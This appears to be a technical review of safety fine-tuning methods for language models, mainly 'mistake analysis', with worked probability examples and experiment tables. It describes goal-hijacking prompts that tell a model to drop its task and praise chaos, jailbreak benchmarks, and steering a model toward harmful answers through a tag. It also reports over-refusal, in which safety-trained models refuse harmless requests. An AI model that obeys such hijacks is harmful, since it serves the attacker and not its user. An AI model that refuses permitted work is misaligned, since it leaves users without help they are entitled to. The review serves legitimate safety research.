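Suppose the model has only two possible answers to the wifi request. It recommends VeryEasyHack with probability 0.6 and advises against hacking with probability 0.4. Before training on critiques, its critic assigns each answer a 0.5 chance of being harmless. After training, the critic assigns a 0.1 chance to the VeryEasyHack answer and a 0.9 chance to the advice against hacking.

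If $v(y)$ is the critic's probability that answer $y$ is harmless, the probability of $y$ under the reminder is

$$p(y\mid x,\text{harmless}) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,v(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y'\mid x)\,v(y')}$$

For the VeryEasyHack answer after training, the numerator is $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. The denominator is that number plus the term for the advice, $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, which gives 0.42. The result is $0.06 / 0.42$, or about 0.14.

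| Answer | Critic's probability of "harmless" | Probability without the reminder | Probability with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeryEasyHack, before training on critiques | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Advice against hacking, before | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| VeryEasyHack, after | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Advice against hacking, after | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.86 |

The better critic lowers the probability of the harmful answer from 0.60 to about 0.14, but only with the reminder. Without it, the model behaves like a mixture of a harmless author with weight 0.42, who recommends the app 14% of the time, and a harmful author with weight 0.58, who recommends it 93% of the time. The weighted average is still 0.60.

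The argument from Bayes' theorem depends on the assumption that training on critiques doesn't change $p(Y\mid X)$, so any gain it explains must come through the reminder. If a model trained by mistake analysis is safer than a good-answer model when neither has a reminder, training on critiques must have changed $p(Y\mid X)$, and Bayes' theorem doesn't explain the gain.

The reminder can also help a model that has never trained on a critique. Suppose the untrained critic is weak, and gives the harmful answer 0.3 and the other answer 0.7 instead of 0.5 each. The reminder then lowers the probability of the harmful answer from 0.60 to 0.39 before any training on critiques. The training should get credit only for the further fall from 0.39 to 0.14. A fair experiment would test both models with and without the reminder, and credit the critiques only with the difference between the models.

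The arithmetic also shows why it matters that the training critiques are all condemnations. The formula depends on the ratio between the critic's two probabilities. If the critic learns to give every answer a 0.1 chance of being harmless, the harmful answer has probability 0.60 with the reminder, the same as with the useless critic. If it gives 0.1 to the harmful answer and 0.3 to the good one, the harmful answer falls only to 0.33. The good answers elsewhere in the training data don't fix this directly, because the model is trained only to write them, not to approve them. Adding some critiques that find nothing wrong would be an easy remedy.

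By the same argument, if a user's prompt sets the tag to "harmful" instead, the probability of the VeryEasyHack answer rises from 0.60 to 0.93. A better critic would therefore make the model easier to steer toward harmful answers as well as harmless ones. Luo and colleagues' method, which puts feedback before the request, has the same weakness. The team exploits something similar in step 1 when it asks Alpaca for bad answers, although Alpaca has had no safety training.

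### Nothing makes the critic and the author agree

All of this arithmetic assumes that the critic and the author are two views of a single probability distribution, so that improving one while holding the ordinary answers fixed would have to improve the other. But a language model computes the probability of a verdict from one prompt and the probability of an answer from another, and neither sum in the loss penalises inconsistency between the two. The model could therefore become an excellent critic and go on answering as before, even with the reminder.

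Models do contradict themselves in this way. In the same month as the mistake-analysis paper, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) that ChatGPT could answer 15 when asked for 7 + 8 and then call "7+8=15" false. Averaged over five tasks, none of which involved harmful questions, GPT-4's judgment of an answer matched what it had been trying to write 76% of the time.

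The team tested Alpaca-30B, a larger relative of the model in the mistake-analysis experiments, on harmful questions. They asked it for either a harmless or a harmful reply, then asked it whether the reply was harmful. Its verdict matched the original instruction 51.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This was probably mainly because its replies often ignored the instruction, since it classified replies correctly 86% of the time. If so, the model may often ignore the reminder too, which is an instruction of the same kind. Encouragement raised Alpaca-7B's share of harmful answers from 47% to 72%, which suggests that such instructions can have a real effect, but probably not the full effect that Bayes' theorem requires.

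Li and colleagues looked only at answers the model had written itself. *RankAlign* (2025) argues that the two skills should agree over every candidate answer, including ones the model would be unlikely to produce. The difference matters when a developer trains the critic on harmful answers from a dataset, because the critic may become good at judging those but remain poor at judging the harmful answers the model would actually give.

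Later work set out more carefully how the two should be related. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, imagine a rational agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong unless someone asks for a wrong one. For such an agent they prove that

$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}\cdot r$$

Here $p_V$ is the probability the agent assigns to an answer being correct, $p_G$ is its probability of giving that answer when asked for a correct one, and $p_{G'}$ is its probability of giving that answer when asked for an incorrect one. The factor $r$ accounts for how readily the agent would give that answer in each case. The relation is close to the one in the wifi example, with "correct" in place of "harmless".

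The formula shows why an answer's raw probability poorly predicts the model's verdict on it. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but a sensible speaker asked for an example will say helium far more often. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore subtract a measure of how common an answer is before comparing the two skills. On an instruction-following task, this raised the correlation between answer scores and verdicts from 0.16 to about 0.4 for Google's Gemma-2-9b. Some of the apparent disagreement had come from comparing the wrong quantities, but much of it remained. Rodriguez and colleagues say that language models are not rational agents of this kind, and they add a loss term, absent from mistake analysis, that pushes the two skills into agreement.

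### The best reply

Chen and colleagues could best reply that the model uses the same parameters to write critiques and answers. To write that the VeryEasyHack answer invades a neighbour's privacy, the model has to represent the difference between breaking into a network and getting lawful help with one. Training strengthens that representation, which the model can also use when it answers. The reminder may help because its words, "harmless, ethical, and inoffensive", are the opposites of those that open many critiques, so the prompt evokes the same ideas.

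This claim is looser than the one from Bayes' theorem, and probably better. It doesn't require the critic and the author to agree exactly. It also allows training on critiques to change the model's ordinary answers, so some benefit should appear even without the reminder. But it doesn't imply how large the benefit should be, or guarantee that there will be any.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that a model can improve at answering questions and judging answers together. They asked Alpaca-30B for answers and verdicts on them, kept only the pairs that agreed, and fine-tuned the model on both. After one round, consistency between answers and verdicts on harmful questions rose from 51.6% to 79.7%. The score for the model's replies rose from 0.75 to 0.87, and the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 86% to 96%. The consistency carried over to categories of harm that were missing from the training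 data.

But this isn't quite the transfer that mistake analysis needs, because the model also trained on its own better replies. In a control run, the team fine-tuned on all the pairs without removing the ones that disagreed. The verdicts improved from 86% to 91% but the replies stayed at 0.75, so in that run better judgment of harm didn't lead to safer replies. Training on unfiltered replies, including bad ones, may have kept the model's replies from improving. Mistake analysis avoids that by using harmful answers only as context.

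A baseline in the experiments by Rodriguez and colleagues comes closer to mistake analysis, though their tasks are instruction following, coding and naming members of a category. They fine-tuned models on correct answers and on yes-or-no verdicts about correct and incorrect ones, with no loss term to make the two agree. In five of six combinations of model and task, the fine-tuned model got better at scoring correct answers above incorrect ones, and its scores correlated more strongly with its verdicts. The exception was Gemma-2-9b on instruction following, which got worse on both measures. Adding the agreement term, in the better of its two versions, raised the correlation above the baseline's in all six combinations. However, these were scores for fixed sets of answers, and the team did not show that the models' own first-choice answers improved. They also did not train a model on correct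 answers alone, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from the verdicts.

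## What the mistake-analysis experiments show

Chen and colleagues tested mistake analysis on two small models from early 2023. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, while ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese and English chatbot, had been safety-trained and already answered most harmful requests harmlessly. The large gain was on Alpaca, where the team also ran nearly all its checks.

### Alpaca-7B

The team gave each finished model 1,523 test requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the harmful training requests, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

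The team compared mistake analysis with good-answer fine-tuning and with three methods that, like mistake analysis, make some use of bad answers: critique and revision as in Constitutional AI, Chain of Hindsight, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For RLHF, they used reward models that the makers of PKU-SafeRLHF had released. The table gives a range where the team reported more than one result for a method.

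| Training | Harmless rate | Points above good-answer SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Alpaca) | 52.5% | −10.5 |
| Good-answer SFT | 63.0% | 0 |
| Critique and revision | 61.3–62.6% | −1.7 to −0.4 |
| RLHF | 64.1% | +1.1 |
| Chain of Hindsight | 64.7–65.7% | +1.7 to +2.7 |
| Mistake analysis, dataset's bad answers | 71.0% | +8.0 |
| Mistake analysis, Alpaca's bad answers | 72.4% | +9.4 |
| Same, with critiques by GPT-3.5 | 74.1% | +11.1 |

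Chen and colleagues measure their gains against the original Alpaca, so their score of 72.4% is an improvement of 19.9 points. Training on good answers alone accounts for 10.5 of those points, so the critiques account for at most 9.4.

That is still a large gain. RLHF and Chain of Hindsight also learned from the bad answers, but they beat SFT on good answers alone by less than three points. These figures suggest that telling a model which answers were bad helped little unless the training text also explained what was wrong with them.

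Critique and revision probably did poorly for a simpler reason, which is that a model of this size revises badly. *Mixture of insightful Experts (MoTE)* (Liu, Gou and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much the same group, tested this on another 7-billion-parameter chatbot, Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored. Prompting the model to criticise and revise its answers raised its harmless rate from 48.7% to only 50.0%, so fine-tuning on revisions like these can't be expected to help much.

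The mistake-analysis model raised its score without giving less helpful replies. GPT-4 rated its replies to harmful requests 5.39 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 5.30 for good-answer SFT. On ordinary requests, the scores were 6.38 and 6.27.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal a neighbour's mail. The good-answer model suggests taking it from the mailbox while the neighbour is out, or asking the postman for extra copies. The mistake-analysis model replies that this can't be done legally and that the best way to get the mail is to ask for it. Its other sample replies are similar: kidnapping is a serious crime, and forging citizenship papers is against the law. The critiques in the training data gave much more specific reasons, such as leaked login details or unfair grades, but these replies contain hardly any such detail. The team chose the examples, so they are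 only weak evidence, but they suggest that the model learned that such requests are wrong more than it learned why.

### How much of the gap could be chance

If two models have harmless rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ requests each, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The rates are 0.630 for good-answer SFT and 0.724 for mistake analysis with Alpaca's own critiques, and $n$ is 1,523. The formula gives a standard error of 0.0169, or 1.7 points, so the gap of 9.4 points is about 5.6 standard errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 13 points. The formula treats the two sets of requests as independent, but both models answered the same requests, which usually makes the true standard error somewhat smaller.

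By this calculation, several smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The score was 1.7 points higher with GPT-3.5's critiques than with Alpaca's, about one standard error, so the experiment gives little reason to pay for a stronger critic. It was 1.4 points higher with Alpaca's own bad answers than with the dataset's, which is less than one standard error, although Chen and colleagues write that performance "significantly improves" when the model learns from its own mistakes.

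The standard error accounts for chance variation in which requests were in the test, but not in the training run or the answers the model happened to produce. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) evaluated fine-tuned models five times each and found that the same model could give quite different answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues give one figure per model. A gap of 9.4 points is too large for this variation to explain easily, but gaps of two or three points could well disappear if someone repeated the training.

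A more serious doubt is that the baseline may have been weak. After training on 10,260 good answers to harmful requests, the SFT model gave harmless answers only 63% of the time. Bianchi et al. and Lu et al. had made models much safer with about a tenth as many safety examples. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but 63% looks low. The less harmful of PKU-SafeRLHF's two answers to a request may still be a poor one to imitate, which could explain the result. Mistake analysis may therefore have outperformed a model trained on mediocre answers.

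Putting 10,260 harmful answers into the training text did not make Alpaca more harmful, though other work suggests the risk was real. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) found that models trained on insecure code preceded by a warning such as "DO NOT USE" learned to write the code they had been warned against. It advises developers to treat such negative examples as positive ones, because ordinary training has no signal that penalises the warned-against text. Mistake analysis uses the harmful answer only as context, which may have protected Alpaca.

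### ChatGLM-6B and goal hijacking

For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues chose goal hijacking, an attack that still worked on ChatGLM, because an already careful model leaves less room for improvement. In goal hijacking, the user makes one request, then tells the model to ignore it and do something else. In a typical prompt, the user asks the model to repeat a sentence, then tells it to say instead that creating chaos is desirable. The good-answer model complied and added that chaos saves resources and improves social conditions, while the mistake-analysis model declined.

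The team fine-tuned ChatGLM on 500 requests from each category of a Chinese safety dataset, 500 extra goal-hijacking prompts and 50,000 ordinary instructions. They used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The test had 1,915 prompts, including 136 goal-hijacking prompts.

| Training | Harmless rate, whole test | Goal-hijacking prompts answered harmlessly |
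|---|---|---|
| None (original ChatGLM) | 95.3% | 93 of 136 (68.4%) |
| Good-answer SFT | 94.8% | 105 (77.2%) |
| Critique and revision | 95.2% | 107 (78.7%) |
| Chain of Hindsight | 95.2% | 112 (82.4%) |
| Mistake analysis, dataset's bad answers | 95.1% | 112 (82.4%) |
| Mistake analysis, ChatGLM's bad answers | 96.1% | 116 (85.3%) |

The best version of mistake analysis beat good-answer SFT by 11 of 136 prompts, or 8.1 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is 4.7 points, so the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be chance. When both methods used the dataset's bad answers, mistake analysis and Chain of Hindsight tied exactly, so on this attack the written reasons added nothing beyond the labels. With ChatGLM's own bad answers, Chain of Hindsight fell to 108 prompts and mistake analysis rose to 116, but with so few prompts this difference could also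 be chance.

On the whole test, mistake analysis improved on the original ChatGLM by 0.8 points, just over one standard error. This gain may come entirely from the goal-hijacking prompts. If the overall rates include those 136 prompts, as the description of the test set implies, the original model failed on about 47 of the other 1,779 prompts, the mistake-analysis model on about 55, and the good-answer model on about 69. On prompts without goal hijacking, neither form of fine-tuning seems to have made ChatGLM safer, though mistake analysis may have reduced its safety less than training on good answers did.

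Chen and colleagues describe goal hijacking as a new and unforeseen attack. It was new to ChatGLM before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models had trained on hundreds of examples of it. The test used different topics with the same trick. Neither experiment includes an attacker who adapts to the defence by changing the trick.

Some of the prompts are also barely harmful. One is an instruction to say that fear is an unavoidable part of life and courage is only a way of encouraging oneself. The mistake-analysis model refused on the ground that the sentence violated its duties and moral standards. The paper presents this as a successful defence, but a user who wanted the sentence would probably call it over-refusal.

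### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part matters. Chen and colleagues ran their ablations on Alpaca. They varied the source of the harmful answers, whether the critic received a hint that the answer might be harmful, whether that hint stayed in the training prompt, and the number of critiques per request.

| Harmful answers from | Hint when writing critiques | Hint in training prompt | Critiques per request | Harmless rate |
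|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | yes | yes | 1 | 67.4% |
| Dataset | yes | no | 1 | 71.0% |
| Alpaca | yes | no | 1 | 72.4% |
| Alpaca | no | no | 1 | 63.3% |
| Both | yes | no | 2 | 71.2% |

The model that scored 63.3% trained on as many critiques as the one that scored 72.4%. In both cases, the critiques discussed harmful answers from the same source and served as replies to the same neutral prompt. The only difference in procedure was that Alpaca wrote the critiques for the 63.3% model without the hint. That model's harmless rate was almost identical to that of good-answer SFT (63.0%), and so were its scores for the quality of its replies to harmful requests. More training text, a second encounter with every harmful request, and harmful answers in the context were therefore not enough to make Alpaca safer, and the improvement depended on what the critiques said about the answers.

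Good critiques may not account for the full 9.1-point gap, because this model is not a neutral control. Critiques written without the hint are often wrong, as when Alpaca approved the answer that gave out a home address. A model trained on thousands of them may learn to approve of harmful answers, which could cancel a real benefit from the additional examples and leave the score at 63.3%. A neutral control would need commentary of the same length that neither approves nor condemns the answer, such as notes on spelling or style. Researchers later ran length-matched controls for critiques in mathematics, but Chen and colleagues did not.

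The mistake-analysis experiments did not test critiques reduced to one word. If a model trained to write only "harmful" after each bad answer had reached 72%, the explanations would have been unnecessary. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) makes this outcome plausible. It reports that during a critical phase of training, each added wrong example could improve a model's accuracy ten times as much as an added correct one, without any critique. Plausible wrong answers helped most. The Alpaca ablations show that accurate critiques work better than inaccurate ones, but they do not show that critiques with reasons work better than a verdict alone.

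Removing the hint from the training prompt raised the score from 67.4% to 71.0%. The increase is a little over two standard errors, which is consistent with the claim that a model learns more when it has to reach the verdict itself, but doesn't establish it. The model trained with the hint still scored 4.4 points above good-answer SFT, so practice at explaining a given verdict may account for about half of the total gain and practice at judging for the rest, although this split is rough. On ChatGLM, the same comparison gave 110 and 112 hijacking prompts.

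Training on two critiques per request, one of the dataset's bad answer and one of Alpaca's, gave 71.2%, compared with 72.4% for one critique. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two critiques may have conflicted, but the drop is less than one standard error and needs no explanation. The lack of any gain from another 10,260 critiques is more surprising. If the model learned something about a particular harm from each critique, it should have learned more from twice as many. The result is easier to explain if the model mainly learns a general habit of treating certain requests as dangerous, and had already acquired it from the first 10,260.

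### Recognising harm

To test whether training on critiques had improved Alpaca's judgment, the team showed three models requests and answers from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set and asked whether each answer was harmful. The original Alpaca was right 54.5% of the time, the good-answer model 54.9%, and the mistake-analysis model 72.6%.

Training Alpaca on more than 10,000 good answers considerably reduced its own harmful answers but barely improved its ability to recognise bad ones. This is the paper's clearest support for the complaint against training on good answers alone. It also shows that a model can learn to give safer answers without getting better at judging them.

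The original Alpaca's score is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that models judge answers more easily than they write them. Alpaca judged answers correctly 54.5% of the time and answered harmful requests harmlessly 52.5% of the time. The tests measure different things, but a model this poor at spotting harm has no untapped ability to recognize it. The hint supplied the verdicts in the critiques, and when the harmful answers came from the dataset, those verdicts came from the people who had labelled the answers. Mistake analysis seems to have passed human judgments on to Alpaca as prose, more than it brought out judgments Alpaca already had.

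A model trained only on condemnations might call everything harmful. An accuracy of 72.6% probably rules this out, unless nearly three-quarters of the test answers were harmful, but the model could still have a milder bias toward calling answers harmful. Chen and colleagues report only the overall accuracy. A separate figure for harmless answers would have shown how often the model condemned them by mistake.

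Later work on dedicated safety judges also found that critiques help recognition. *SAFETY-J* (2024) trained a model to label answers as safe or unsafe and explain the label. Removing the explanations from training noticeably lowered its accuracy. Accuracy also fell when the explanation came before the label, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data. This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' theory that the critique is a chain of reasoning leading to the verdict, since writing the reasoning first should then have helped. Explanations may instead improve training because they make the model predict more detailed text about each answer.

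The rise in accuracy verifies only half of the argument from Bayes' theorem, though Chen and colleagues offer it as verification of the whole argument. As the theory predicts, the mistake-analysis model judged responses better and wrote safer ones than the good-answer model. But a single round of training produced both improvements, and either could have happened without the other.

### Did the other models get the reminder?

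Chen and colleagues describe the reminder to answer harmlessly as a step of their own method and never mention giving it to the baselines. If the baselines didn't get the reminder, the 9.4-point gap mixes the effect of the critiques with the effect of a better prompt.

The prompt could have a large effect. To collect bad answers, the team gave the original Alpaca the opposite instruction, to behave badly. Placing it in the system prompt, the general instructions before the user's request, raised the share of harmful answers from 47.2% to 55.9%. Placing it next to the response raised the share to 67.1%. Even the smallest increase, 8.7 points, is nearly as large as the whole gap between mistake analysis and good-answer SFT. A reminder to behave well may have a weaker effect than an instruction to behave badly, but it probably has some effect.

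The ablations provide some evidence that the reminder doesn't explain the whole improvement. They used the same settings as the main experiment, so presumably every model in them got the reminder, including the one that scored 63.3%. If so, the reminder alone can't explain why another model scored 9.1 points higher, at 72.4%. But the lower-scoring model was trained on critiques approving of harmful answers, which may have hidden the reminder's effect. Testing the good-answer model with the same reminder would settle this without any new training.

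### A second test by the same group

Liu and colleagues used mistake analysis as a baseline for a newer method, MoTE, so their paper contains something close to a replication, though not an independent one. Kai Chen was a lead contributor to both papers, which share several other authors, and the conference slides for mistake analysis list MoTE in the same family of methods. But the group was now promoting a different method, so it had less reason to make the old one look good.

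These experiments started from Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored 7B and used both helpful and harmful training data from Anthropic's collection of conversations. GPT-4 again judged the answers, and people checked its judgments. The tests also included XSTest, which measures over-refusal, and StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks. The StrongREJECT score here is the average safety over the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best on each prompt. Higher is better in every column.

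| Training | Harmless rate | StrongREJECT safety | Harmless XSTest prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-answer SFT | 66.8% | 0.73 | 71% |
| Critique and revision | 69.9% | 0.78 | 42% |
| Mistake analysis | 80.4% | 0.69 | 74% |
| MoTE | 94.5% | 0.85 | 83% |

Mistake analysis beat good-answer SFT by 13.6 points on plain harmful requests, a larger margin than in the original experiment. Because the advantage also appeared with a second base model and a second dataset, the Alpaca result is unlikely to be a fluke.

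The largest gap in the original paper was the lack of a test for over-refusal, which the XSTest column supplies. Safety training can produce odd refusals. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a safety-trained model called SafeLM refused to describe a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate. In the test by Liu and colleagues, mistake analysis accepted seven or eight more of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts than good-answer SFT did. That difference may be chance, but the result gives no sign that the model became safer by refusing more. Critique and revision, by contrast, gained three points of harmlessness but refused more than half of the harmless prompts.

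Mistake analysis did less well against jailbreaks, scoring 0.69, the lowest of any method in the comparison. Good-answer SFT scored 0.73. What the model had learned about harmful answers did not help it with disguised requests. Chen and colleagues had argued that a model which understands why answers are harmful should cope better with unfamiliar instructions. The goal-hijacking result seemed to support this, but the training data included that attack. The jailbreak test was the only one with a broad range of disguises, and training on good answers alone did at least as well on it.

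Liu and colleagues also print each model's answer to a user who wants to learn to hack other people's computers. The good-answer model recommends online courses, books and practice on one's own machine. The mistake-analysis model gives the same advice almost word for word and adds that online communities can help.

The closest support from outside the group comes from an experiment on pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* added regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text, then tested the models before any supervised fine-tuning. The attack success rate on a set of jailbreak prompts was 9.89% for the ordinary model, 2.92% with the reflections and 1.01% in a version with hints. Commentary on safety reduced harmful output in a setting quite unlike Alpaca's, and on jailbreaks, where mistake analysis had failed to help. But these models were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining,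 whereas Alpaca was trained on its critiques in a short round of fine-tuning at the end, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 9.4 points would remain if somebody else repeated Chen and colleagues' work.

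## December 2023 to 2025: using judgments to find and penalise the wrong words

Mistake analysis trains a model to comment on a harmful answer and leaves the words of that answer out of the loss. Other methods include those words in the loss to make the model less likely to write them. But most of the words in a bad answer are harmless. In "You can use VeryEasyHack", the first two words could also begin a good answer, and penalising them may damage the model's ordinary writing.

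### Lowering the probability of a word

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual penalty in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. They wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For a token $c$ that the model should avoid at position $t$, the unlikelihood loss is

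$$-\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(c\mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the answer. A token with probability 0.9 adds 2.3 to this loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds only 0.01. The pressure is therefore greatest where the model is most inclined to make the mistake.

Welleck and colleagues also trained the model on the correct token at the same position, which they knew because they were working with human-written text. A developer with a harmful answer usually has no correct token to put in place of each bad one. In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) take a substitute from the model itself. At each position in a bad answer, they sample an alternative from the model's most probable tokens and train the model to prefer it. If $s^-$ is the model's raw score for the bad token and $s^+$ its score for the alternative, the loss is

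$$\log\big(1+\exp(s^- - s^+)\big)$$

This is 2.13 when the bad token scores two points higher than the alternative, and 0.13 when it scores two points lower.

The CRINGE loss needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not an explanation. Adolphs and colleagues tested it on a 400-million-parameter chatbot that had learned from Reddit to answer abuse with abuse. A classifier rated 59.4% of the original chatbot's replies to toxic messages as safe. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7% and the CRINGE loss to 94.5%. It rose to 99.9% when the team also used the classifier to label the chatbot's new replies and trained on those. Using the same classifier to grade the test inflates the last result, although the method also scored better on a separate toxicity detector. In one example, the chatbot answered an obscene message by apologising, asking about pets and mentioning its cat.

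So bare labels can make a small model much safer. But the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned only on the good examples, and it doesn't test whether written reasons would have helped.

### Contrastive Unlikelihood Training

In December 2023, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), at Tencent AI Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, proposed using written judgments to find the faulty words. *Reasons to Reject?* calls the method Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT). A judgment can be praise as well as a critique, and the team builds three kinds of training example:

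- a good answer with genuine praise
- a faulty answer with a genuine critique
- the same faulty answer with false praise.

In one example, James buys five four-pound packs of beef at $5.50 a pound. The correct answer is $110, but the faulty answer multiplies the price by the number of packs and gets $27.50. The false praise calls this answer satisfactory.

When a judgment is in the prompt, the model's task is to write an answer that fits it. The faulty answer fits the critique but not the praise, so its faulty words should be more probable after the critique. If $j^-$ is the critique and $j^+$ the false praise, CUT marks as faulty the set of positions

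$$U=\{t : \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,j^-,y_{<t}) > \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,j^+,y_{<t})\}$$

The team chose $\lambda$ from 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. A low value marks more innocent words, and a high value misses more faulty ones.

The presence of any feedback changes what a model expects to read next. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) reports a test of this in mathematics, in which researchers reversed the verdict in the feedback and left the rest unchanged. Nearly two thirds of the feedback's effect on token probabilities stayed the same. Comparing two opposite judgments cancels much of this shared effect, while the simpler comparison, between the critique and no judgment at all, would leave it in.

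Once CUT has marked the faulty words, it computes a loss on the whole faulty answer with no judgment in the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=-\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{t\notin U}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\alpha\sum_{t\in U}\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the length of the answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The marked words get the unlikelihood loss, and the others get the ordinary SFT loss. CUT adds a second loss that trains the model on good answers in the usual way and on faulty answers with their critique in the prompt. The model is therefore still trained to write the whole faulty answer, but only after a critique of it, as in Luo and colleagues' later method.

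### One sentence, with invented probabilities

Suppose the faulty answer is "You can use VeryEasyHack", each word is one token, and $\lambda$ is 1.2. The critique is that the answer helps someone break into a neighbour's network.

| Word | Probability after critique | Probability after false praise | Ratio | Probability with no judgment | Loss used | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.03 | 0.30 | ordinary | 1.20 |
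| can | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.58 | ordinary | 0.54 |
| use | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.30 | unlikelihood | 0.36 |
| VeryEasyHack | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 0.02 | unlikelihood | 0.02 |

With $\alpha$ at 1, the four losses average 0.53. Most of that comes from the penalty on "use". The app's name has the highest ratio but adds almost nothing, because the model was already very unlikely to write it.

CUT has no neutral category, so a faulty word that it misses becomes a target. If the ratio for "use" had been 1.1, training would have made the word more probable after a request for help with hacking. Even when detection works perfectly, "You can" remains a target after this request. Training on the remaining words makes sense for a sum with one wrong number, where most of the answer is worth imitating. It is riskier for a harmful answer, because a compliant opening makes the model more likely to produce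 the rest.

The false praise could also mislead a model that has had no safety training. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, such a model may treat a "satisfactory" answer as one that explains how. The app's name would then be more probable after the praise than after the critique, and CUT would train the model to write it.

### CUT's results are about general quality

Xu, Cai and colleagues did not test CUT on harmful requests. They fine-tuned two models, LLaMA2-13b, previously trained only to continue text, and its chat version, on 1,317 answers with judgments from the Shepherd dataset. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned models' answers with those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model. In a separate experiment, the team trained models on 10,827 of Saunders and colleagues' summaries and measured how closely the models' own summaries matched reference texts.

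| Training | AlpacaEval wins, from LLaMA2 | AlpacaEval wins, from LLaMA2-chat | Summary score, from LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 81.1% | 10.9 |
| The answers, ignoring judgments | 7.6% | 27.2% | 33.2 |
| Critique and revision | 4.0% | 79.3% | 25.4 |
| The answer, then its judgment | 7.1% | 33.2% | 38.5 |
| The answer, with its judgment as context | 10.2% | 36.7% | 35.3 |
| CUT | 62.6% | 87.2% | 39.7 |

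The abstract reports a lead of 52 points over the best baseline. According to a note to the ablation results, the Shepherd data contained no satisfactory answers, so the model trained on "the answers" was imitating 1,317 faulty ones. That would explain why LLaMA2-chat fell from 81% to 27% after this training. It also means that the 52-point lead is not a lead over fine-tuning on good answers.

Critique and revision is a fairer comparison because it trains on corrected answers. CUT beat it by 8 points when both started from LLaMA2-chat, which can revise reasonably well. The lead was much larger when both started from plain LLaMA2, probably because a model without chat training revises badly. Still, CUT learned from the same faulty answers that made the other models poor, so treating some of the words in those answers differently evidently made a large difference.

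On summarisation, by contrast, most of the benefit came from training the model to write judgments, without penalising wrong words. A model trained to write the answer and then its judgment, which is the closest of these methods to mistake analysis, scored 5.3 points higher than one trained on the answers alone. CUT added only another 1.2 points.

The closest thing to a safety result is the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to common falsehoods. CUT raised LLaMA2's accuracy from 36.3% to 49.4% and the chat version's from 45.4% to 48.8%. A model with a higher score may still comply with harmful requests, such as explaining how to break into a network.

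The team also had GPT-4 judge LLaMA2-chat's own answers and repeated the training with fresh instructions. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 81.1% to 91.4% over four rounds, then fell slightly in the fifth. GPT-4 both wrote the judgments and graded the test, so some of this gain may reflect a closer fit to the kind of answer GPT-4 rates highly. It was harder for the team to train a good judge of its own. Using LLaMA2-chat trained on 5,000 of GPT-4's judgments as the judge produced a 3.4-point gain, but a version also trained on the Shepherd data marked an answer of 100 as wrong while giving 100 as the correct answer.

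### PT-ALIGN

Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025), a different group based mainly at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, applied unlikelihood training to safety in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*. Their method, PT-ALIGN, has the model write an answer that is as harmful as possible, so there is little doubt about which words to avoid, even without judgments.

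The team starts with ten areas of harm, such as fraud and privacy violation. The model divides each into ten topics and writes harmful requests about them. The team then gives the model the beginning of a rule for answering safely and another for answering badly, and the model expands each into a full set of rules. With each set of rules and a few worked examples in the prompt, the model writes one harmless and one toxic answer to every request. This produced 16,020 requests with both answers from fewer than 50 human annotations, although Google's Gemini wrote the seed examples.

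PT-ALIGN leaves the rules and examples out of the final training data. It applies the ordinary SFT loss to the harmless answer and the unlikelihood loss, with a weight of 0.4, to the toxic answer. It doesn't penalise the opening tokens that the two answers share. If the harmless answer begins "You can ask your neighbour", the penalty on "You can use VeryEasyHack" starts at "use" and covers every token after it, including harmless ones.

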